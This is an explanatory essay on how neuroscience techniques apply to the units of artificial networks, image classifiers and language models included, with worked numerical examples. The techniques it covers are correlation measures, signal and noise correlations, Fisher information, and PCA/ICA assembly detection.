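# Neuroscience methods for analysing correlated activity across clusters of units in artificial neural networks

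## Why neuroscientists study neurons in groups

Nerve cells, or neurons, signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Neuroscientists once recorded spikes from one neuron at a time, but they can now record from thousands at once. They have developed statistical methods to measure how similarly two neurons behave, sort neurons into groups, and summarise a large network in a smaller description. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers and large language models, also consist of many simple connected elements whose joint activity is hard to interpret. Researchers have started to apply the same methods to them.

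Researchers studying artificial networks already use some methods from neuroscience, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. Representational similarity analysis, which compares two systems by looking at which pairs of inputs each treats as similar, was first used on brain data and later applied to artificial networks. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a network's internal activity, are essentially what brain-imaging researchers call multi-voxel pattern analysis.

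### From voltage to a table of numbers

An electrode in brain tissue records voltage, and researchers have to extract the spikes from it. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) describes the usual steps. Researchers filter out the slow part of the signal, mark each moment when the voltage crosses a threshold, and cut out the short waveform around it. One electrode picks up several nearby neurons, whose waveforms differ in shape, so a sorting program groups the waveforms by shape and assigns each group to one putative neuron. People often have to correct the result by hand. Sorting errors can affect later analysis. For example, if the program splits one neuron into two, the data will contain two supposed neurons that look suspiciously alike.

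The next step is to count how many spikes each neuron fired in each short window of time. *Computation-Aware Kalman Filtering with Model Selection for Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses monkey recordings in which these windows are 5 or 20 milliseconds long. Other researchers smooth the spikes into a firing rate and average it over repeated trials.

Calcium imaging instead uses a microscope to film neurons that contain a fluorescent indicator. The indicator brightens when calcium flows into a neuron, which happens when the neuron fires. This gives a dense, smooth signal rather than sparse, sharply timed spikes, and in larval zebrafish the method records tens of thousands of neurons at once.

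Either way, the result is an activity matrix, a table with one row per neuron and one column per moment, trial or input. If an experiment has 100 neurons, 50 time windows and 4 conditions, a researcher can lay the conditions side by side to get a matrix with 100 rows and 200 columns. Each row then shows one neuron's activity over time, and each column shows the state of the whole recorded population at one moment.

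The procedure is much shorter for an artificial network. A researcher feeds in each input and records the number that each unit (artificial neuron) produces. Running 10,000 images through a layer of 512 units gives a matrix of 512 rows and 10,000 columns, with no sorting errors or missing rows.

### Covariance and correlation

The simplest question to put to an activity matrix is whether two rows rise and fall together. Write $x_{it}$ for the activity of unit $i$ in column $t$, $\bar{x}_i$ for the unit's average, and $T$ for the number of columns. The covariance of units $i$ and $j$ is

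$$\mathrm{cov}(i,j) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_{it}-\bar{x}_i)(x_{jt}-\bar{x}_j)$$

A column adds to the sum when both units are above their averages or both below, and subtracts from it when they are on opposite sides. The correlation divides the covariance by the two standard deviations, $s_i$ and $s_j$:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(i,j)}{s_i\, s_j}$$

This number always lies between -1 and 1. Here are two units and five inputs:

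| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Unit B | 8 | 5 | 11 | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| A minus its average | 0 | -2 | 2 | -1 | 1 | |
| B minus its average | 0 | -3 | 3 | -6 | 6 | |
| Product | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | |

The products add up to 24, so the covariance is 24/5 = 4.8. The squared deviations average 2 for unit A and 18 for unit B, so the standard deviations are √2 and √18, and their product is √36 = 6. The correlation is 4.8/6 = 0.8.

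If unit B's activity were ten times larger throughout, the covariance would rise to 48 and the correlation would stay at 0.8. Most grouping methods therefore start from correlations, because with covariances the units with the largest variations in activity would dominate the grouping.

With only five inputs, chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 or more about one time in fifteen, because 8 of the 120 possible orders of unit B's values correlate that strongly with unit A. Shuffling a unit's values like this is the simplest null model. It shows what result a method gives when the structure it is meant to detect is absent.

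Correlation can also miss relations that aren't roughly linear. If one unit takes the values -2, -1, 0, 1, 2 and another takes their squares, the first completely determines the second, but their correlation is zero. A single coefficient can mix two sources of similarity. *Neural population coding* (Panzeri, Macke and colleagues, 2015) separates these into signal correlation (similar average responses across stimuli) and noise correlation (shared trial-to-trial fluctuation in responses to the same stimulus).

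### Hebb's cell assembly

The idea that the brain works through groups of co-active neurons predates the means of recording them. The psychologist Donald Hebb had tested brain-surgery patients in Montreal and found their scores puzzling. One man had an IQ of 160 or higher after losing a prefrontal lobe. Hebb also knew of a woman, described by another researcher in 1937, who scored 115 after losing the entire right half of her cortex. If a concept depended on one cell or one pathway, operations like these should have wiped out many concepts.

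Hebb (1949) proposed in *The Organization of Behavior* that a frequently repeated stimulus slowly builds a "cell-assembly", a diffuse set of neurons that can act briefly as a closed system. The assembly forms through changes at the synapses, the contacts between neurons. *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* reprints his postulate that when cell A repeatedly takes part in firing cell B, some growth or metabolic change makes A more effective at firing B.

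Hebb used vision as an example. Fibres from the first visual area of the cortex spread widely into the neighbouring areas, so the cells that a pattern excites there are scattered among cells it doesn't excite. Each time the pattern returns, it excites the same cells together, and the connections among them strengthen. Eventually activity can circulate among them for perhaps half a second or a second. Hebb pictured the structure as an irregular three-dimensional lattice with many alternative routes, so the assembly could keep working after damage removed some of them.

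*The influence of Cajal and Lorente de Nó* (Brown, 2026) traces the idea of the cell assembly through Hebb's unpublished notes. Hebb's main source was the anatomist Rafael Lorente de Nó, who had shown that neurons form closed loops in which activity might keep going after a stimulus ends. In his first draft, Hebb called the assembly a "lattice". He also left out inhibitory synapses, through which one neuron suppresses another, so his theory explains more about neurons that fire together than about neurons that suppress each other.

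*Multiple Approaches to the Investigation of Cell Assembly in Memory Research* points out that Hebb based the idea of cell assemblies on psychological experiments, at a time when researchers could not record the neuronal activity needed to test it. If the members of an assembly are scattered among unrelated cells, a map of the tissue won't reveal them, but a recording of their shared activity might. Shared activity doesn't prove that neurons are connected, though, because two unconnected neurons will correlate if a third drives them both. Neuroscientists now often use "cell assembly" to mean any group of neurons that tend to be active at the same time, without Hebb's claim about how the group formed.

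### From single neurons to populations

For decades after Hebb, the standard experiment put an electrode next to one neuron and looked for the stimulus it preferred. With this method, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges at particular locations, and won a Nobel prize. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, attribute the focus on single, clearly tuned neurons partly to the limits of the equipment. Clearly tuned neurons are relatively uncommon, and neurons with no clear preference often carry considerable information about the task, especially when researchers analyse many of them together.

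Suppose, for example, that one neuron fires at a rate of 10 + s + c, where s is the strength of a stimulus and c reflects the animal's choice, and another fires at 10 + s − c. A rate of 12 in the first neuron could mean s = 2 and c = 0, or s = 1 and c = 1, so that neuron's rate alone is not enough to determine s or c. The average of the two rates is 10 + s, which depends only on the stimulus.

Many real neurons show mixed selectivity, meaning that each responds to a combination of several task variables, and the combination can change within a single trial. Bayones and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which an animal feels two patterns of vibration, two seconds apart, and reports whether they match. Neurons in the premotor cortex keep signalling the first pattern until about halfway through the second. Then signals for the particular pairing of patterns appear and feed into the decision.

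The other reason for the change was better recording equipment. According to Panzeri and colleagues, tools for recording many neurons at once became widely available in the 1990s. In 2015, they wrote that such methods could record up to hundreds of neurons in behaving animals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, reports recordings of several thousand neurons with electrodes and about one million neurons in the mouse cortex with calcium imaging. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) credits large-scale recording with popularising what some call the neural population doctrine, the view that populations of neurons should be the primary object of study.

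Recording neurons simultaneously gives more information than recording the same number in turn. Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, used two new probes to record an average of 1,139 neurons per session in mice. They then discarded channels to simulate an older probe, which left 285 neurons. Four times as many neurons means about sixteen times as many pairs, roughly 648,000 compared with 40,000. They also looked for pairs in which one neuron's past activity helps to predict the other's. One recording with the new probes found more of these links than four simulated smaller experiments with the same total number of channels, because many of the pairs were never recorded together in the smaller experiments.

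Neurons in a population need not contribute equally or fall into distinct classes. Panzeri and colleagues describe work in which a small, highly informative subset carried essentially all the information in the recorded population. Bayones and colleagues stress that a population can keep several signals separate even when its neurons form a continuum.

### The parts of an artificial network

A unit in an artificial network takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The unit's output is called its activity. Units are usually arranged in layers, each feeding the next. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. AlexNet, an image classifier that helped start the current wave of AI, has 8 layers and 60 million parameters, most of them weights.

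In a recurrent neural network (RNN), the units also feed back to one another. The activity at each step depends on the new input and the activity at the previous step, so it develops over time, somewhat as it does in a brain.

A transformer, the design behind most large language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Part of what a layer adds comes from its attention heads, which move information between positions. A head at one position computes a weight for each earlier position and brings over a weighted sum of the information there. The rest of what the layer adds comes from a block of ordinary units that works on each position separately.

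A researcher can build an activity matrix from a transformer with a row for each of these ordinary units and a column for each position in each text. A thousand texts of 500 tokens each give 500,000 columns. An attention head produces a whole vector at each position, so a researcher who wants heads as rows must first reduce each vector to one number, perhaps its length. The correlations will depend on that choice.

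### What access changes

Neuroscientists work from a sample of the brain's neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet captured more than 90 percent of the neurons in any organism's brain at once with single-spike resolution. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) estimates that the amount of data from electrical recordings doubles about every seven years. If neuron counts kept that pace, going from a thousand neurons to a million would take about seventy years. Optical recording is limited because light scatters in tissue, and too much of it heats and damages the cells.

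When some neurons go unrecorded, it may be impossible to work out how a network computes, however long the recording. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) examines this problem in small networks with hidden units. In networks that compute parity (whether the number of active inputs is odd or even), a recording depends on the hidden units only through the product of their fidelities, roughly how reliably each one passes on its signal. Two hidden units with fidelities of 0.9 and 0.4 therefore leave the same recording as two with 0.6 and 0.6, because both products are 0.36. Recording internal units can also distinguish systems that behave identically. For one such pair, recording one internal unit identified the system with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units did so after about four.

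Barrett and colleagues explain that a researcher studying an artificial network can measure every unit's response to any input, read every weight, and look up all the training data. Researchers can also use calculus to work out how a small change in any weight affects the output. They can switch off any unit, which is called a lesion or ablation, to see what the network can no longer do. In living brains, experimenters can activate or silence chosen cells using optogenetics, which controls neurons with light, but doing this neuron by neuron is still hard.

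In lesion experiments, a unit's activity has been a poor guide to whether the network needs it. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment on image classifiers that measured how strongly each unit preferred one class of image and how much accuracy fell without that unit. The two measures had little relation to each other. A later analysis, which looked at the worst-hit class instead of overall accuracy, found a weak relationship. Some highly selective units were critical for their class, but many were unimportant. Correlated activity could easily be a poor guide to whether the network needs a cluster of units, too.

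Artificial networks are also hard to understand, even with full access to them, as Barrett and colleagues say. But full access lets a researcher check a method by hiding most of the units, running the analysis on the rest, and comparing the result with the complete network.

Most artificial networks lack the spikes and anatomy that neuroscientists rely on. Without spikes, methods based on precise spike timing cannot be used. Spiking networks are an exception, and *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) correlates pairs of neurons in consecutive layers of such networks. Without anatomy, the order of units in a layer is arbitrary, and shuffling them, with the weights rearranged to match, does not change the network's output. Topographical networks, which *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) favours as a model of the visual system, do arrange their units spatially.

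Activity in artificial networks also often has no time dimension. In an image classifier without feedback, each unit has one value per image, and the columns of the activity matrix have no natural order. In a transformer, the columns follow the order of the text, but positions in a text are not moments in a continuous process.

The last difference is that a neuron's response to the same stimulus varies from trial to trial, and recording conditions drift. Unless someone adds randomness, a trained artificial network gives the same activity every time it gets the same input, so both standard deviations in the formula are zero and the noise correlation of two units is undefined.

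## Separating shared tuning from shared fluctuation

To separate signal correlation from noise correlation, neuroscientists show each stimulus several times.

### Splitting a correlation in two

Here are two neurons' responses to three stimuli, with two trials each:

| | Stimulus 1 | Stimulus 1 | Stimulus 2 | Stimulus 2 | Stimulus 3 | Stimulus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 4 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 16 |
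| Neuron B | 11 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 14 |
| A's average for that stimulus | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| B's average for that stimulus | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| A minus that average | -1 | 1 | -1 | 1 | -1 | 1 |
| B minus that average | 1 | -1 | -1 | 1 | 1 | -1 |

Across all six trials, the raw correlation is 0.45. To separate shared tuning from shared fluctuation, a researcher first averages each neuron's responses to each stimulus, which gives 5, 10 and 15 for neuron A and 10, 5 and 15 for neuron B. The correlation of these averages is the signal correlation, here 0.5. The researcher then subtracts the averages from the individual responses and correlates the remainders to get the noise correlation, here -0.33. So the neurons have partly similar tuning, but when A fires more than usual for a stimulus, B tends to fire less. The raw correlation is still positive because the averages vary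 much more than the remainders.

When every stimulus has the same number of trials, the covariance of the averages and the covariance of the remainders add up exactly to the total covariance. In this example, they are 25/3 and -1/3, for a total of 8. The correlations don't add up this way because each is a covariance divided by its own pair of standard deviations.

Researchers combine data from different stimuli in slightly different ways. *Visual information is broadcast among cortical areas in discrete channels* puts the remainders for all stimuli into one long list, as in the table. *Interpretation of correlated neural variability from models of feed-forward and recurrent circuits* (Pernice and Azeredo da Silveira, 2018) calculates a separate correlation for each stimulus and averages the results. Another option is to divide each remainder by the neuron's standard deviation for that stimulus,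 so that stimuli with large fluctuations don't dominate.

Signal correlations can be calculated from neurons recorded on different days, but noise correlations require simultaneous recording, as Hofmann and Chacron (2018) explain in *Population Coding and Correlated Variability in Electrosensory Pathways*. Neuroscientists generally think noise correlations arise from shared inputs, whose fluctuations reach both neurons at once.

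Trial shuffling removes the noise correlation between two neurons without changing either neuron's average response or variance for any stimulus. For each stimulus separately, a researcher randomly reorders one neuron's trials, so that each response is paired with one the other neuron gave on a different trial. *Task-phase-specific dynamics of basal forebrain neuronal ensembles* uses 100 such shuffles per pair to find the noise correlation expected by chance. With 100 trials, two independent neurons will typically show a correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative, so measuring the noise correlation of a single pair requires many trials.

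### Noise correlations in a motion area

Real noise correlations are often no larger than that. Liu, Haefner and Pack (2016), in *A neural basis for the spatial suppression of visual motion perception*, recorded from area MT, a part of the visual cortex that responds to motion, while two monkeys watched a striped patch drift for 50 milliseconds and reported its direction with an eye movement. The size of the patch varied from trial to trial. The electrodes picked up two to eight neurons a day, for a total of 165 neurons and 370 pairs.

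The mean noise correlation was 0.099. One example pair had a signal correlation of 0.61 and a noise correlation of 0.21. Pairs with more similar tuning tended to have higher noise correlations, and the correlation between the two measures across all pairs was 0.32.

The experiment examined why monkeys judged large high-contrast patches worse than small ones, even though a larger patch excites more neurons. On a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (complete loss), the monkeys' loss of performance averaged 0.48, while the average neuron's loss of sensitivity was only 0.27. The neurons that stayed most sensitive to large patches were those whose noise correlations most closely followed their signal correlations, although their noise correlations were no higher on average than those of other neurons. In the researchers' model, this pattern helped explain the monkeys' poor performance, along with the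 neurons' loss of sensitivity and a decision process that relied mostly on neurons near the centre of the patch.

### How correlated noise changes information

To see why the pattern matters more than the average, neuroscientists use linear Fisher information. It measures how precisely a weighted sum of the neurons' responses can reveal a small change in the stimulus:

$$I = \mathbf{f}'^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbf{f}'$$

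The vector $\mathbf{f}'$ lists each neuron's slope, the change in its average response per unit change in the stimulus. The matrix $\Sigma$ has the neurons' noise variances on its diagonal and their noise covariances everywhere else. The reciprocal $1/I$ is the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate of this kind can have.

For two neurons with noise variances of 1, slopes $f'_1$ and $f'_2$ and noise correlation $c$, the formula becomes

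$$I = \frac{f_1'^2 + f_2'^2 - 2c f'_1 f'_2}{1-c^2}$$

If both slopes are 1 and the noise is independent, the information is 2. A noise correlation of 0.2 lowers it to 1.6/0.96 = 1.67, because the best estimate adds the two responses and so keeps the shared fluctuation. If one slope is 1 and the other is -1, the same correlation raises the information from 2 to 2.4/0.96 = 2.5, because the best estimate subtracts one response from the other, which partly cancels the shared fluctuation.

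Small correlations have large effects in big populations. For $N$ neurons with slopes and variances of 1, and the same correlation $c$ between every pair,

$$I = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)c}$$

One hundred independent neurons would have an information of 100. With $c = 0.1$, they have 100/10.9, or about 9.2. A thousand neurons have about 9.9, and the information stays below 10 however many neurons are added. If half of the hundred neurons have a slope of -1 instead, the same correlation of 0.1 between every pair gives an information of 100/0.9, or about 111, which is more than independent neurons would have.

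### The sign rule and its limits

These examples illustrate the sign rule, under which noise correlations help when they have the opposite sign to the signal correlations. Hu, Zylberberg and Shea-Brown (2014), in *The Sign Rule and Beyond*, proved that if every pair in a population meets this condition, the linear Fisher information is higher than with independent noise. In their theorem, the signal correlation has the same sign as the product of the two slopes.

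Noise correlations with the same sign as the tuning correlation are only sure to reduce information when they are weak. Suppose that two neurons have slopes of 1 and 0.5. With independent noise the information is 1.25, and a noise correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 1, consistent with the sign rule. A correlation of 0.8 brings the information back to 1.25, and 0.9 raises it to 1.84. When the two neurons' noise is nearly identical, subtracting one response from the other removes most of the noise but keeps the difference between the slopes. Hu and colleagues showed that the best noise correlations always lie at the edge of what is mathematically possible, and that following the sign rule does not always lead to them.

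The edge exists because the correlations in a population must be consistent with one another. If neuron A moves exactly with B, and B with C, then A must move with C. The sign rule calls for negative noise correlations between neurons with the same tuning, but eight neurons can't all have pairwise correlations below -1/7. In *Consistency requirements determine optimal noise correlations in neural populations*, Zylberberg, Turner and colleagues (2013) measured cells in the retina that respond to particular directions of motion. Every pair had a small positive noise correlation, whether its signal correlation was positive or negative. These correlations broke the sign rule for many pairs, but they were close to optimal in a model of eight such cells.

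### Noise that looks like a change in the stimulus

Because neurons in real populations differ in their tuning, positive noise correlations don't necessarily put a ceiling on information. Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, showed that the only correlations that do are proportional to the product of the two neurons' slopes. They add a specific term to the covariance matrix:

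$$\Sigma = \Sigma_0 + \varepsilon\,\mathbf{f}'\mathbf{f}'^{\top}$$

This extra noise moves the whole population exactly as a real change in the stimulus would, so nothing that reads the neurons can tell the two apart. If $I_0$ is the information without the extra term, then

$$I = \frac{I_0}{1+\varepsilon I_0}$$

The same equation can be written as $1/I = 1/I_0 + \varepsilon$. The variance of the best estimate is $\varepsilon$ larger than it would otherwise be, as if the stimulus itself were jittering. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an $I_0$ of 100 gives an $I$ of 50, an $I_0$ of 1,000 gives 91, and $I$ cannot exceed 100. For neurons with slopes of 1, this term adds 0.01 to each covariance. If the variances are near 1, that is a tenth of the average correlation in the motion area, so it is very hard to detect by measuring pairs of neurons.

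Researchers instead look at how information grows as they include more neurons. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, recorded 273 to 386 neurons simultaneously in the primary visual cortex of mice watching drifting stripes. After trial shuffling, the information grew in proportion to the number of neurons. In the original data, each added neuron contributed less than the one before, and the growth fitted a formula in which information levels off at a ceiling. The researchers estimated that tens of thousands of neurons would hold 95 percent of the information, in an area that has hundreds of thousands.

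Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, reached the opposite conclusion from recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice. The largest patterns of shared noise overlapped with the change that the stimulus produces, but not enough to stop information from growing as neurons were added. By their fitted curve for one mouse, doubling the number of neurons raises the information by about 43 percent, whatever the starting number.

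The newer recordings contain about sixty times as many neurons, which favours the conclusion that there is no ceiling at the sizes recorded so far. But both groups extended a fitted curve beyond their data. The retina passes on limited information, so there must be a ceiling somewhere, and Moosavi and colleagues say their theory leaves out this limit. Both groups found that noise correlations make the neurons redundant.

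Redundancy can increase while a population comes to carry more information. Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, followed two monkeys for weeks as each learned two tasks that involved judging the orientation of a pattern. They measured redundancy as the information in the shuffled trials minus the information in the real ones. Redundancy started near zero in all four cases and rose as the monkeys improved. The information in the real trials also rose in three cases and showed no significant change in the fourth. The researchers concluded that each neuron had come to carry more of the information that the others also carried. The average noise correlation did not change systematically, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the effect.

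Fisher information also applies only to small changes in the stimulus and does not account for what happens to the signal afterwards. According to *Theory of enhanced-by-coincidence neural information transmission* (2025), correlations that reduce the information in a population can still help transmit that information, because the next neuron may respond more reliably to inputs that arrive together.

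### What counts as noise in a deterministic network

A trained artificial network does not vary between runs on the same input, so there is nothing to shuffle and $\Sigma$ has no inverse. To use any of these methods, the researcher has to choose a source of variation, and the meaning of the correlations depends on that choice.

One source of shared fluctuation is the input. In *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*, Yang, Walker and colleagues (2021) distinguish noise that arises inside an animal from variation in irrelevant features of the stimulus, and call correlations caused by the latter nuisance correlations. To measure them in an image classifier, a researcher could record a layer's responses to a thousand photographs of dogs, subtract each unit's average response to dogs, and correlate the remainders between units. Differences in pose, lighting and background would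 all contribute to these correlations.

Two units with a high nuisance correlation might share tuning to a feature the researcher has ignored, such as grass in the background. If the researcher also labelled the backgrounds, the same covariance would count as signal. Nuisance correlations can therefore show which units vary together within a class, but they aren't evidence of a shared internal disturbance.

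The fluctuations left after subtracting a unit's average response can also contain information about the feature of interest. Yang and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds positively to an edge between dark and light, and equally negatively when the two sides are swapped. If both versions are equally common, the unit's average response is zero at every angle, so it appears to have no tuning. But the size of its response still depends on the angle, and a later layer could recover the angle by squaring the response. An analysis that subtracts the average would treat all of this information as noise.

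In *Fisher Information Flow in Artificial Neural Networks*, Weimar, Rachbauer and colleagues (2025) used physical noise in the input. They photographed a small shape in light so dim that camera noise was stronger than the image, and trained a network to estimate the shape's horizontal position. They measured the Fisher information about the position in each layer. In a network where each layer feeds only the next, the full Fisher information can never increase from one layer to the next, but linear Fisher information can, because a nonlinear layer may turn information into a form that a weighted sum can use. They therefore passed each layer's activity through random nonlinear transformations with more and more outputs, until the linear measure levelled off.

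A well-trained network kept most of the information from input to output, even though its layers greatly reduced the number of dimensions. Further training lost some of this information through overfitting, so the measure can show when to stop training. Redundancy is expected in such a network because a layer can't contain more information about the position than the noisy photograph does, however many units it has. In a very wide layer, correlations between units must therefore limit the information.

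Such measurements need a lot of data. With a limited sample, the estimated information is too high, so Weimar and colleagues subtract $2d/(N\Delta\theta^2)$, where $d$ is the number of units, $N$ the number of samples and $\Delta\theta$ the change in the stimulus used to estimate the slopes. For 512 units, 10,000 samples and a stimulus change of 0.1, the correction is about 10.

Language models have another source of variation because they usually pick each new token at random from the probabilities they compute. Activity at every prompt position is still the same on every run. Runs differ only after the model has picked different tokens, because it is then processing different texts. Correlations across these runs are nuisance correlations again, with the model's own output as the varying input.

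Dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units, creates variation inside the network and can be left on after training. If it switches off each unit independently, it adds no correlated noise within that layer, but the next layer has noise correlations because its units share inputs. Suppose one unit adds inputs 1 and 2, another adds inputs 2 and 3, and each input has independent noise of variance 1. The two sums each have a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1, so their noise correlation is 0.5. If the second unit gave input 2 a weight of -1, the correlation would be -0.5. Pernice and Azeredo da Silveira use a similar formula to infer possible wiring from correlations in the mouse auditory cortex. In an artificial network the weights are available, so the correlations are mostly useful for checking such inferences.

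Researchers can also add noise with correlations they choose. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) did this with a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. They measured how a distortion such as motion blur changed the activity of one layer and computed the covariance of those changes. They then added random noise with that covariance to the layer and retrained the later layers on undistorted pictures. For comparison, they used noise that kept each unit's variance but had no correlations, and noise with the same variance for all units. All three kinds of noise had the same average variance.

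On strongly blurred pictures, the network with correlated noise classified 64 percent correctly. Accuracy was 29 percent with either kind of uncorrelated noise and 30 percent with no noise, so the benefit came from the correlations. However, noise fitted to one distortion usually did little against others, and stronger noise lowered accuracy on undistorted pictures. The experiment shows that correlated noise can help a network, but the researchers chose the correlations themselves, using a nuisance covariance measured by changing the input.

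Some researchers assume noise without adding or observing any. *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models* (2025) examines language models that process a text in several parallel streams and average the results. It treats each stream's output as an ideal representation plus an error, and examines how correlated the errors are. The arithmetic is the same as for the identical neurons above. Averaging eight streams would cut the error variance to an eighth if the errors were independent, but only to 56 percent if the correlation between errors were 0.5. Researchers can't measure these errors by repeating an input, because they don't have the ideal representation.

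The term "noise correlation" can cause confusion because *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (Kang, Richards and Sabatini, 2026) uses it for a training method rather than a measure of whether two units fluctuate together. The method adds noise to units and correlates that noise with changes in the network's output to estimate how each unit affects the output.

The neuroscientists' procedure works unchanged on networks built from analog hardware, whose units have physical noise. *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks* (2021) found that correlated noise did the most damage, and that nonlinear units make noise less correlated across a layer. In *Internal noise in hardware deep and recurrent neural networks helps with learning* (2025), correlated noise added directly to the units' activity greatly reduced the accuracy of a network trained without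 it but barely affected networks trained with it, even when the noise was stronger than in training.

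## Finding co-active groups with principal and independent components

A correlation describes two neurons at a time, and 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs. To find groups of co-active neurons, neuroscientists often use principal component analysis (PCA) followed by independent component analysis (ICA). This method needs no stimuli or repeated trials, so researchers can run it on recordings from a sleeping animal or on any activity matrix from an artificial network.

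### Counting the groups

Lopes-dos-Santos, Conde-Ocazionez and colleagues (2011), in *Neuronal Assembly Detection and Cell Membership Specification by Principal Component Analysis*, describe the first steps. Researchers start with spike counts in short time bins and standardise each row by subtracting the neuron's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If $Z$ is the resulting matrix, with $n$ neurons and $B$ bins, the correlation matrix is

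$$C = \frac{1}{B}ZZ^{\top}$$

In PCA, the first principal component is the list of weights, with squares adding up to 1, that gives the weighted sum of the neurons' activity the largest variance. Each later component does the same among lists at right angles to all the earlier ones. The components are eigenvectors of $C$, and the variances are the corresponding eigenvalues.

The eigenvalues add up to $n$. If the neurons were independent and the recording infinitely long, every eigenvalue would be 1. If $k$ neurons all have correlation $r$ with one another and zero correlation with the rest, they contribute one eigenvalue of $1+(k-1)r$ and $k-1$ eigenvalues of $1-r$.

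In a real recording, chance alone spreads the eigenvalues around 1. For independent neurons, random matrix theory predicts that they will stay between the two Marchenko–Pastur limits:

$$\lambda_{\pm} = \left(1 \pm \sqrt{n/B}\right)^2$$

Researchers count each eigenvalue above the upper limit as one group. With 100 neurons and 10,000 bins, the limits are 0.81 and 1.21. Ten neurons with pairwise correlations of 0.2 produce an eigenvalue of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the procedure detects them. Three neurons with pairwise correlations of 0.05 produce an eigenvalue of only 1.10, so it misses them. With 90,000 bins, the upper limit would fall to 1.07, and the procedure would detect the three neurons too.

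The ten-neuron group also has nine eigenvalues of 0.8, just below the lower limit, so ten eigenvalues fall outside the limits, one for each member. Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues found the same match in simulations, as long as the assemblies fired strongly enough. In one set of simulations, 40 neurons fired about once per bin, and the members of each assembly fired more in 0.5 percent of the bins. The number of eigenvalues above the upper limit equalled the number of assemblies when active members fired at least five spikes per bin. With weaker firing, the method found too few assemblies. The limits are reliable only when there are more bins than neurons.

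### Why principal components blend assemblies

The eigenvalues show how many assemblies there are, but the eigenvectors often don't show which neurons belong to each. Suppose neurons 1, 2 and 3 form one assembly and neurons 3, 4 and 5 form another, equally strong and active at independent times. The first principal component gives all five neurons positive weights, so it rises when either assembly is active. The second, which must be at right angles to the first, gives neurons 1 and 2 positive weights, neurons 4 and 5 negative weights of the same size, and neuron 3, which belongs to both assemblies, a weight of zero. Neither component matches either assembly.

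PCA can also combine two assemblies in one component when they share no neurons. If their eigenvalues are equal, any mixture of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector, and PCA returns an arbitrary one.

ICA looks for better directions within the space of the components PCA kept. It treats the activity as a mixture, $X = AS$, where each row of $S$ is the activity of one hidden source (here, an assembly) and $A$ contains the weight of each neuron in each source. ICA assumes that the sources are independent and that at most one follows a bell curve. Mixing independent signals brings their distribution closer to a bell curve, so ICA searches for the weighted sums of the activity whose distributions are furthest from a bell curve.

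Excess kurtosis, a number that is zero for a bell curve and large for a signal with long quiet periods and rare bursts, shows why this works. If the activations $s_1$ and $s_2$ of two assemblies are independent and have the same variance and the same excess kurtosis $\kappa$, then

$$\mathrm{kurtosis}(\cos\theta\, s_1 + \sin\theta\, s_2) = \kappa\,(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta)$$

This equals $\kappa$ when the sum contains only one assembly and $\kappa/2$ when it contains both equally. Rotating the components until this value peaks therefore separates the assemblies. Unlike sparse autoencoders, which represent activity with a large dictionary of features, ICA can't return more sources than there are units.

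### Membership and activation

The next step is to decide which neurons belong to each assembly. *Detecting neural assemblies in calcium imaging data* (Mölter, Avitan and Goodhill, 2018) tested a version in which a neuron is a member if the size of its weight in a component is more than two standard deviations above the mean for that component. A neuron can pass this test for several components, so assemblies can overlap.

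To track an assembly over time, researchers take its list of weights $w$ and the standardised activity $z_t$ in bin $t$, and compute

$$a_t = z_t^{\top}(ww^{\top})z_t = (w^{\top}z_t)^2$$

Suppose an assembly has four members, each with a weight of 0.5. If all four are two standard deviations above their averages, the activation is 4² = 16. If only one is, and the others are at their averages, the activation is 1. But a single neuron eight standard deviations above its average would also give 16. Setting the diagonal of $ww^{\top}$ to zero prevents this, because only pairs of neurons then contribute. The activation becomes 12 for the joint event and 0 for the single neuron.

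Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues applied their method to 14 neurons in a rat's hippocampus and 42 in the part of its cortex that processes touch, while the rat explored new objects. They found three assemblies, two of which included neurons from both areas. They separated overlapping assemblies with a clustering step rather than the now-common ICA.

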